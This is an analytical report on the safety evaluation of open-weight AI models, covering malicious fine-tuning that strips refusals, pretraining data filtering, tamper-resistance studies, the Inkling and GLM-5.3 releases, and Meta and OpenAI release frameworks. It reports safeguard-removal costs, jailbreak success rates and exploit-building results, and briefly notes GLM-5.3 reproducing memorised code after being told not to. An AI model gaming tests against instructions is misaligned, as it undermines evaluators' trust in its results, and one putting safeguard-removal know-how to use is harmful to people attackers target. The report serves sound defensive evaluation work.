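o3 was already behind OpenAI's best work when gpt-oss came out. In July 2025 the company had launched ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as having High capability in biology and chemistry. That made o3 convenient as a model known to be strong but, in OpenAI's judgement, not yet over the line.

Closed models have since improved substantially. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World-Class Biology, compared with 54.8% for o3 and 47.9% for the fully fine-tuned gpt-oss in the 2025 study. The test conditions may have differed, for example in web access, but the 13-point gap over o3 is large. GPT-5.6 Sol also beat every human expert who had taken any of SecureBio's four knowledge tests.

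An older model like o3 can still be a useful comparison. If OpenAI was right that o3 fell short of High capability, a new open-weight model that scores below o3 on the same tests probably falls short too. But few strong new models are likely to score that low, because open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and o3 came out in April 2025. A developer whose fine-tuned model beats o3 learns only that this argument for release no longer works. It then needs to know what score would indicate danger, which OpenAI has not published.

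OpenAI could at least update the comparison, because it still uses the same kinds of test. Its safety report on GPT-5.5 Instant, a later model, again covers ProtocolQA and Tacit Knowledge. The comparison would also need newer rival open models, preferably ones given the same malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI has also published the weights of its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which are meant for jobs such as filtering and labelling content. It recommends the original gpt-oss models for chat, but Cisco points out that people can still run the safeguard models as chatbots or fine-tune them to remove their refusals. A developer's stated purpose for a model does not limit what an attacker can turn it into, so the argument for simulating an attack applies to these models too.

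## Removing dangerous knowledge before training

An attacker who removes a model's refusals, or turns it back into a base model, can only bring out knowledge that is already in the weights. If the developer kept dangerous material out of the pretraining data, the attacker might gain little even from a perfect copy of the base model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough public test of this idea. Its results, first released in August 2025, were much more encouraging than OpenAI's report the same month that halving the biology data for gpt-oss had made no visible difference.

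### How the filter works

The researchers began with 24,453 scientific documents on subjects related to biological threats. They had a language model pick out key terms from these documents to make a blocklist, then searched every training document for those terms. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two blocked terms and went straight into the training data.

The rest could go to a second, slower check by a small text classifier, which the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier estimated how likely each flagged document was to be hazardous, and the filter dropped those that scored above a set threshold. In the paper's illustration, a sentence about Albert Camus passes the first check. Advice to cover your cough mentions pathogens, so it goes to the classifier, which keeps it.

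Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips and used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model. At $3 per chip-hour, it would cost about $8,600.

The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The baseline model was trained on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main pretraining data and 9% of a final phase of higher-quality text. The "weak filter" model used the same filtered main data, but in the final phase the researchers kept the nearly half of flagged documents that the classifier cleared. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little. None of the models went through instruction training, so trained refusals could not confuse the results.

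### What the filtered models lacked

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions whose answers are fairly harmless but stand in for more dangerous knowledge. Models can sometimes guess the answer from how the options are written, so the researchers also tested them without showing the list of options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Four tests of general knowledge and language showed no overall loss outside biology.

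The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal signals when a dangerous subject comes up.

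Filtering protected much less well against an open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and supplied the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models could answer well because they could still use facts from the abstract that they had not learned in training. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but fine-tuning combined with the open-book method defeated every defence the researchers tried.

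Web search could therefore restore some of the knowledge that filtering removes. But looking up one fact is easier than planning a long project in an unfamiliar field, and human experts search their own subject better than novices do. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether large models that lack knowledge of a field have the same disadvantage as human novices.

### The price of putting the knowledge back

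O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of that length takes about ten hours on one H200 chip and costs about $50. They consider this enough to reverse the safeguard, provided the attacker has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

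Suitable text may be the larger expense for an attacker. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think a good fine-tuning set could require tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert work. Truly hazardous material may be even harder to collect. But the filter achieves little if attackers can download an equally capable model trained on unfiltered data.

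### Safeguards added after pretraining

Unlearning and tamper-resistant training start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge or behaviour and aim to make it hard to recover. Developers of these methods often report that the protection survives thousands of fine-tuning steps, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best methods have lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them.

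This problem was already clear in 2024, when Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined two prominent defences, RepNoise and Tamper Attack Resistance. According to *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), changing the random seed, the training software or the fine-tuning data was enough to overturn the original conclusions.

Zloczower and colleagues tested whether defences hold up when an attacker keeps training the model. They applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful exchanges at three speeds. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it had been at release. At the fastest speed, the defended versions of Llama 3.1 ended up almost exactly as harmful as the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one of the four models, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the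 model's general ability.

*TamperBench* reports similar results for a wider range of attacks. It tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while lowering the model's general test score by no more than a tenth.

These two studies measured whether models would answer harmful requests, while *Deep Ignorance* measured what they knew. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made a closer comparison, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In their largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much medical text as undoing a well-known unlearning method. Filtering out individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents raised this to 13 times.

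The strongest result so far comes from combining filtering with unlearning during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and, at regular intervals during training, made the model worse at predicting some of them. They then measured how much medical text a model with about a billion parameters needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

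| Safeguard | Medical text needed to undo it | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering of individual words and phrases | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

Even the best of these methods failed after 2 million tokens, about 0.01% as much text as the model had seen in pretraining. The figure for filtering alone is about 3,000 times smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The models and filters differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the tests. A model can learn to predict the wording of medical papers fairly quickly without being able to answer hard questions about them. A developer's statement that its model "resists" some number of tokens therefore means very little unless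 the developer also says which test it used.

### Evidence at larger scale

The models in *Deep Ignorance* have 6.9 billion parameters, still more than those in any of the controlled filtering studies that followed in 2026. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 5 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford tested models with up to 1.8 billion. Leading open-weight models can have a trillion, so the case for filtering their training data rests on trends among much smaller models.

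Filtering mostly works better on larger models. Rathi and Radford's largest model, trained without medical words and phrases, was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to training with about a 30th of the computing power. Both effects grew with model size. Roland and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, although they trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more facts about each subject and so miss more when it is absent.

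It is less clear that filtering becomes harder to undo as models grow. Roland and colleagues gave every model the same half a million tokens of the missing text, and the larger models recovered less. But in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the text needed to undo document filtering fell slightly with model size, from 130,000 to 100,000 tokens.

Maiwald and colleagues studied protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models with up to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models did worse on tasks involving viruses, especially at the larger sizes, and about the same on other proteins. Restoring the lost performance cost more for larger models, but even at 3 billion parameters, someone with the relevant data could do it with at most about $80 of computing time.

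Filters also miss some of the unwanted text. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, the filter missed much of that text, and the model still learned most of what filtering was meant to keep out. They got better results with a method that confines what the model learns about each dangerous subject to a separate part of the network, which the developer can delete before publishing the weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also reports that a method of this kind holds up better than filtering as more of the unwanted text goes undetected.

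Developers of large models filter their training data but rarely publish enough detail for anyone to judge the result. O'Brien and colleagues looked at several announcements of data filtering and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, or how it had checked that the filter worked. Some filters do not target dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future training.

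### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Filtering works best when an ability depends on specific facts that appear in a small share of documents. Much of the knowledge relevant to biological weapons is like this. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is much less effective against general tendencies such as toxicity, which do not depend on precise knowledge.

Even in biology, hazardous knowledge is hard to separate from ordinary knowledge. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) compared a model's representations of ordinary virology questions and hazardous biology questions, and found that 43% of the ordinary questions fell within the region that contained 90% of the hazardous ones. They argue that a model should keep the hazardous knowledge because it then refuses more precisely. Their method assumes that the developer keeps the weights private, so it does not help with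 an open-weight release.

In cybersecurity the overlap is much greater. Someone looking for a flaw in a program reads the code, works out what it does with unexpected input, and tests the idea, just as a programmer does when fixing a bug. A developer could remove articles about hacking and leave nearly all of this ability in place. Removing the programming data as well would ruin the model for programming, one of its main uses. Casper and colleagues still list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question.

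*CyberFactory* (2026) shows how much hacking skill an attacker might add to a model that can already program. It trained a general-purpose Qwen 3.5 model on examples of security work, which raised the model's score on CyberGym, a test of whether models can reproduce known software flaws, by 28.5 percentage points to 58.1%. OpenAI's cybersecurity training of gpt-oss had improved that model very little, though on different tests. If a few rounds of further training can add as much skill as *CyberFactory* found, keeping security articles out of pretraining is a weak defence.

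The cybersecurity result from Roland and colleagues is not good evidence to the contrary. They removed security research papers from the training data but left in nearly all ordinary code, then measured how well the model could predict the text of similar papers. A model could do badly on that test and still be good at finding flaws in software.

### How to check that a filter worked

Testing the released model cannot show that filtering the training data worked, because refusals would hide any dangerous knowledge the model still has. The developer needs to test the original base model or a version with the refusals removed. This is one of the best reasons to test a base model.

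The developer should test the refusal-removed version too, because post-training can add knowledge, for instance through distillation from a stronger model trained on unfiltered data. Roland and colleagues do not know whether post-training would preserve the separation they created. An outside evaluator without the base model can remove the released model's refusals, or retrain it as Morris did with gpt-oss-20b.

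A low score also has to be compared with the score of an unfiltered model, since the filtered model might have been weak in that subject anyway. O'Brien and colleagues trained an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data for this comparison. Doing that for a leading model would double the cost of training, but a developer could train a much smaller pair, one with the filter and one without.

The developer should then fine-tune the model on the missing subject and record how quickly its score rises. Greenblatt and colleagues often needed only one worked example to recover a hidden programming ability. A jump that fast would suggest that the filter had missed the knowledge, while a slow rise over millions of tokens would suggest that the model was learning it for the first time. The developer should also report the cost of the retraining, including obtaining the text.

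Finally, the evaluator should repeat the test with web search and relevant documents available, both before and after the fine-tuning, because testing only without these sources would make a filtered model look safer than it is. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences for open weights, but they warn that it does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it.

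## Two releases of 2026: Inkling and GLM-5.3

Thinking Machines released the weights of Inkling, a very large model, on July 15, 2026, after testing versions that did not refuse harmful requests, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. Z.ai, a Chinese company also called Zhipu AI, released the weights of GLM-5.3, another very large model, in late August. It had held them back for two weeks because it considered the model so good at hacking. But the public evidence about a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals came from Anthropic, an American competitor, a month after the release.

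### What Thinking Machines tested

Inkling accepts text, images and audio and has 975 billion parameters, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026). The company also released a smaller model, Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of test that the company ran on both models.

The company's own staff tested what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. They also tested the models on ordinary harmful requests, tasks with tools, and harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

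Four outside organisations had early access. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI looked for breaches of Thinking Machines' rules for its models, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about suicide or eating disorders. None found a danger meaningfully greater than existing open models pose. FAR.AI's work is most relevant to misuse by an attacker, but Thinking Machines does not say whether FAR.AI had a version without refusals.

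For the third kind of test, Thinking Machines fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran its weapons and cybersecurity tests on them. It concluded that these versions gave no new help with such tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It did not report the versions' scores, the training data or the computing power it used.

The model card does include scores for the released model's refusals. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a safety benchmark, Inkling scored 78.0%, compared with 71.3% for Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 and 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But Thinking Machines writes that refusals can't be treated as a durable safeguard once the weights are public. Readers can compare Inkling's refusals with those of its rivals, but they must rely on the company's own account of what the model can do without them.

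Thinking Machines says the fine-tuning is meant to reveal worst-case abilities, but it describes only removing refusals and doesn't mention further training in dangerous fields, as OpenAI did. It therefore seems to have tested a model with its refusals removed but not one with its capabilities maximised. This may not matter much in biology, where OpenAI's extra training added little, but it matters more in cybersecurity, given how much further training improved the Qwen model in *CyberFactory*.

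### An argument from what people can already download

Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It argued that people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous fields, that removing Inkling's refusals had not revealed much greater ability, and that defenders were already dealing with models at this level.

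Inkling's general scores support this. It scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, while GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. A model that is much worse at ordinary command-line work is unlikely to be better at hacking, although this is little evidence about its abilities in biology.

Thinking Machines calls it "important but not sufficient" to find that a model does not advance the most dangerous capabilities. A weaker model can still add risk if it is easier to use, so the company also considered how accessible and customisable Inkling is, and its ability to handle images and sound. Unlike gpt-oss, Inkling can process images, which could make it more useful in a laboratory. Other open models could already do this, and one of them, Kimi K2.6, scored 79.0% on a visual reasoning test on which Inkling scored 73.5%. Audio may be newer to open models, since the model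 card has no audio scores for any of the five open-weight models it compares with Inkling. Thinking Machines does not report whether images or sound made any dangerous task easier.

Inkling also takes a lot of hardware to run. The full version needs 16 H200 chips, and a compressed version needs eight. This excludes users who only have a home computer, but not those willing to rent the chips.

The model card reports that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests that are indirect or phrased as role-play, and it recommends adding separate filters. These can protect a company's product but would not stop an attacker.

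Thinking Machines proposes widening access to stronger models in stages. A developer might begin with a hosted service for a few vetted users, then open it to the public under monitoring, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports doing so. Defenders could use the early stages to fix their software. The company has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, and it plans to publish a more detailed framework that includes conditions for stopping.

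### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai tried a much faster version of this. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, it said it would delay the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes a tiered rollout in which only vetted security partners could use the most sensitive features for building attacks. Z.ai also announced new safeguards against malicious requests and published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities across 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel.

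The delay was unusually cautious for a developer of open-weight models. Z.ai had reason to take the risk seriously, because it had co-written a framework on the subject with the safety organisation Concordia AI. But two weeks is only ten working days, half the time the EU Code describes as appropriate for most outside evaluations. The vetting also lost most of its effect once the weights were public.

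Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, has a long table of capability scores, several of them for hacking. It reports no safety tests and no results for a version with refusals removed or with further training in a dangerous field.

### The same base model, twice the score

According to its model card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, and all of its improvement comes from post-training. This is very useful for deciding which version to test. The scores below are Z.ai's own. An exploit is code or data that uses a flaw to make software do something its owner does not want.

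| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find and reproduce software flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Build exploits for known flaws, with credit for partial progress | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym | Build exploits within six hours | 39 of 869 tasks | 130 of 869 tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Finish long tasks at a command line | 4.6% | 28.3% |

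GLM-5.3 was only slightly better at finding flaws but two to three times as good at exploiting them. A developer that tested only the base model would have recorded the same result in June and August and missed the whole increase. The base model might have produced some of these exploits after a great many attempts, although repeated attempts help least with long tasks like these.

The two releases also show how far the worst recoverable model can be from the released one. Anyone who had the GLM-5.2 weights in June, along with Z.ai's skill, data and computing power, could have made something at least as good at hacking as GLM-5.3. The model card does not give the cost of the post-training, so it is hard to tell which attackers could have afforded it.

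Z.ai writes that this ability "developed faster than we expected", but DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws. Z.ai did not intend the even larger improvement in exploiting them. If training a model to find flaws also makes it better at exploiting them, a developer cannot predict how dangerous the model will be from the skills they meant to teach it.

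### Anthropic's tests

On September 29, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The analysis compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier and limited to trusted security organisations because it could build sophisticated exploits without human help.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a second test, with 100 tasks from other open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

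Neither test is large enough to separate the two models. If all 410 attempts were independent, the first result would be consistent with anything from a three-point lead for GLM-5.3 to a six-point lead for Claude Mythos Preview. The real uncertainty is greater because the models attempted ExploitBench's 41 tasks repeatedly.

An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an attack from a known flaw in eight hours, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

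The safeguards did little to limit this. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic also made a version with refusals removed, which took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost roughly $4,400. It estimated that an experienced team would need about $1,200. The change reduced GLM-5.3's refusal rate on clearly harmful requests from more than 90% to between 2% and 12%, and the model did no worse on science questions.

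Even $4,400 is less than 0.5% of $1 million, the low end of the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for its attacker. Most attackers would not have to pay it, because, as Vonk notes, other people had put modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release.

### How far behind the best closed models

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had published its own assessment on September 17. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far but put it about four months behind the leading American models. At first sight, CAISI's figures make the gap look much wider than Anthropic's do. The ExploitGym percentages in Z.ai's row are calculated from the number of tasks solved.

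| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | American model | How the tester counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ExploitBench | 12% | 14% (Claude Mythos Preview) | Complete exploits only, per attempt |
| CAISI | ExploitBench | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) | Best of three attempts, with partial credit |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) | Partial credit |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | 44.4% (best US score) | Best of three attempts |
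| Z.ai | ExploitGym, six hours | 15.0% | 28.4% (Mythos 5) | One attempt |

The difference comes partly from the scoring and partly from what GLM-5.3 was compared with. Anthropic compared it with a model it had announced in April. CAISI used the best American scores available. Z.ai used Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model that only vetted organisations can use, as Baptista and Chen reported at the launch. GLM-5.3 launched in August and nearly matches Anthropic's April model, which puts it about four months behind, so CAISI and Anthropic broadly agree.

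Both tested the American models with their safeguards switched off. This is the right way to compare ability, but the public can't use those versions, whereas anyone can remove the safeguards from GLM-5.3.

Other evaluators have since confirmed that the model is unusually capable. GLM-5.3 completed three of the security company Irregular's 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). No other open model has done as well in Irregular's tests, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar assessment. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in an evaluation published on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

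Irregular also found that, in separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after the researchers had told it not to. This is a reason to be careful with the scores, because ExploitBench uses known flaws and a model may have learned something useful about them in training. The day-long browser session is better evidence on this point because the flaws were new, but it was only one session.

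GLM-5.3 refuses most clearly harmful requests, but it did not refuse any of Irregular's offensive tasks, probably because technical work on a flaw in a test environment looks too much like ordinary security research. The same thing had happened with gpt-oss. The released model and the refusal-removed model may therefore score about the same on this kind of test. Their scores can differ greatly in biology, but the public tests of GLM-5.3 have concentrated on hacking. CAISI (2026) had already found in July that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison, so a biology test of a refusal-removed GLM-5.3 would be worth running.

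### A competitor's evidence

Anthropic sells access to its own models and does not publish their weights, so it benefits if customers and governments come to see a cheap open rival as dangerous. Vonk points out that Anthropic ends its report by asking governments to test the successors to GLM-5.3. This conflict of interest is a reason to check Anthropic's results, and those on the model's ability are broadly consistent with the results from CAISI and Irregular.

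Fasano and colleagues write that the three techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. This comparison is less even, because Anthropic could try only one of the techniques through Claude's hosted service, which does not permit the other two. The comparison shows that keeping weights private protects a model. It does not show that Claude's trained refusals would survive if Anthropic published its weights. They probably would not, since *TamperBench* found an effective attack on every open-weight model it tested.

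Anthropic describes GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards" and, according to Vonk, does not mention the two-week delay. Z.ai did train the model to refuse harmful requests, but that training took few resources to undo. Z.ai does not appear to have answered Anthropic's analysis publicly and did not immediately respond when reporters asked about Irregular's findings.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has questioned how much the danger has mattered in practice. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by October 6, more than a month after its release, and that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no records with its developer, and investigators may never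 learn which model they used.

### Before and after release

Outside testers told Z.ai little it didn't already know about its model's raw ability. The company's launch figures showed that exploit-building performance had more than doubled, and CAISI's score on ExploitBench was only seven points higher than Z.ai's. Z.ai could also have expected weak safeguards, since CAISI had reported in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed the model to help develop exploits.

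The new information was about what happens when someone changes the weights. Z.ai could have learned this during its two-week delay, since 2,200 GPU-hours takes about a day and a half on a cluster of 64 chips. The result would have shown that any refusals added in those two weeks could not support the case for release. If Z.ai did run such a test, publishing the result would have let outsiders judge its decision before the weights were public.

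Inkling's developer tested a modified version before release but published no scores, so outsiders can't confirm what it found. The developer's conclusion is still believable because Inkling was behind other open models in general ability.

Z.ai could not have made the same argument for GLM-5.3. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3, then a leading open model, failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. Closed models with their safeguards off did so about 20 times on average. CAISI gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32% and later gave GLM-5.3 61.1%. On marginal risk alone, GLM-5.3 was a large step for open-weight models.

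GLM-5.3 was a much smaller step relative to closed models than to open ones. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.3 is now part of the baseline for marginal risk, so the next developer could publish a model just as good at building exploits and conclude that it adds almost no risk.

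## What US and European developers promise about open weights

Thinking Machines and Z.ai each described their precautions when they released a particular model. OpenAI and Meta have also published general safety frameworks that say in advance how they will test their strongest models and what would stop them from releasing one. Both companies have released open-weight models, so outsiders can compare some of the promises with what happened.

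If a company writes in its framework that it "will" fine-tune a model before publishing the weights, outsiders can hold it to that. A company that writes that it "may", or describes what it "typically" does, can skip the step without breaking a promise. A company whose framework does not mention fine-tuning might still do it, but outsiders can't count on it.

### Meta's promise to train a more dangerous version

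Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 7, 2026, covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It commits Meta to carrying out "domain-specific capability training to attempt to upper bound the capabilities of the model" if the company is considering publishing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune the model through a hosted service.

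This means testing a capability-maximised model. Removing refusals alone, as Thinking Machines described doing with Inkling, would not be enough under Meta's rule.

The promise is also a change for Meta. When it tested an earlier open-weight model, it left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models.

Meta is less firm about removing refusals. Its methods "may include" making a helpful-only version, and its risk assessments "typically" use a version from before safety measures are added. A model that has extra biology training but still refuses could score close to zero on openly dangerous questions, as gpt-oss did before OpenAI removed its refusals. Meta does promise to follow best practices to avoid underestimating a model, and leaving strong refusals in place would be hard to reconcile with that promise. But Meta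 does not explicitly commit to testing a version with both refusals removed and skills increased.

In cybersecurity, Meta adds tests as access to the model widens. For internal use, it tests the base model. For its own apps and hosted access, it also tests the model with tools and supporting software. For an open-weight release, it adds tests of the model after fine-tuning. The framework's glossary does not define "base model", so the term could mean the pretrained checkpoint or just the model without extra software. The order of the tests is sensible either way, since a base-model test alone would have missed the difference between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

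Meta also makes commitments that are useful for long hacking tasks. It will give AI agents software suited to the task and a generous allowance of tokens, up to the model's limit or the point where more stop helping. Its staff will read records of the agents' attempts to look for failures that would be easy to fix.

Even so, the result cannot be a true upper bound. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* more accurately treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling".

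### An attacker who can retrain the model

When Meta tests its safeguards, it assumes that attackers are competent and motivated. For open-weight releases, it also considers "adversaries capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". Its scenarios for biological and chemical weapons range from small cells with little or moderate skill to expert groups with extensive resources. Its threat modelling also includes states.

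Meta does not specify how much money, computing power or data an attacker might have. It says only that it "may" consider monetary costs and other obstacles, such as access to computing power, restricted materials or laboratories. Meta could therefore keep its promise with a very cheap training run, and the EU Code has the same weakness.

Meta is still studying the risk from AI that controls drones and other machines. For this risk, it suggests testing with publicly available supporting software. It reasons that anyone with highly effective private software could probably build a specialised model anyway. OpenAI made a similar argument about gpt-oss. An objection to both arguments is that a capable group might publish its improvements for anyone to use.

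Meta promises more disclosure about individual models, in preparedness reports that should describe elicitation methods, the time and resources spent, and the access that internal and external evaluators had. Meta's *Scaling how we build test advanced AI* adds that the reports will explain "where our evaluations fell short". A report with all this information would let readers work out what kind of attacker Meta had simulated, even though the framework doesn't specify a budget.

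### What would stop Meta from releasing a model

Meta rates a model as "High" risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of the catastrophic scenarios in its framework. In the first version, from February 2025, the rule for this level was "Do not release". Since April 2026 it has been "Deploy with mitigations", provided that the safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta also lowered the threshold for High, so more models should now receive that rating. Previously, the main standard was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario.

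This is a reasonable tradeoff for a hosted model, which Meta can filter and monitor. With open weights, Meta has only the safeguards inside the model. Given Meta's own description of attackers, it should almost never be able to bring a High-risk model down to moderate risk and publish the weights. Meta does not state that conclusion, and its thresholds leave some room to avoid it.

In biology, Meta gives an example of what it would accept from a model above moderate risk. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a refusal test linked to SecureBio, and at least 40% under a typical set of attacks. A model with refusals as weak as those of Anthropic's altered GLM-5.3 would probably fail. But Meta does not say whether the typical attacks include fine-tuning. If they consist only of prompts, an open-weight model could pass even if its refusals were easy to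 remove by fine-tuning.

The 40% figure is low even for prompt attacks. If an attack fails 40% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who tries three times has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Meta calls the numbers illustrative and says it may raise them for more dangerous models or releases.

Meta starts its cybersecurity testing with simple capture-the-flag challenges. If a model scores below 75% at pass@10 in every category, without hints, Meta rates it moderate or lower and does not need to run harder tests. The fine-tuned version would also have to meet this standard before an open-weight release.

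Ten attempts are few for software that an attacker can test privately. If attempts were independent, a model with a 5% chance of solving each challenge per attempt would score about 40% at pass@10 and comfortably meet Meta's first check. With 90 attempts per challenge, the same model would solve 99% of them. A developer that publishes weights could easily also report results for a higher number of attempts.

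A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally High risk, and Meta will not release it in that form before completing harder tests. Meta gives two examples of results that would confirm the rating. In one, the model breaks into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms, in at least one of ten attempts. In the other, it produces working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

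GLM-5.3 came close to the second example, and may have met it, when it combined several unknown flaws into a working attack on a popular browser. That depends on whether the attack could plausibly cause widespread casualties or significant financial loss, which is how Meta defines a critical flaw. Meta would at least struggle to justify a moderate rating if one of its own models produced the same result.

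Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk makes the final decision. Meta also considers the benefits of a release, which it admits involves subjective judgement. It promises to study whether a model with strong cyber skills would help defenders more than attackers, and to consider giving defenders access first. Z.ai's two-week delay briefly applied the same idea.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

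OpenAI divides its rules between two documents. The Preparedness Framework, revised in 2025, sets the danger levels OpenAI used for gpt-oss. The Frontier Governance Framework, published on May 28, 2026, explains how OpenAI's practices meet new laws. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The 2025 Preparedness Framework is the more specific of the two about which version to test. It calls for a version that almost never refuses dangerous-capability questions, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what evaluators should add for models whose weights OpenAI will release. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss later that year. The study by Wallace and colleagues did much more than the framework calls for, but OpenAI has not promised to repeat all of it for every open-weight model.

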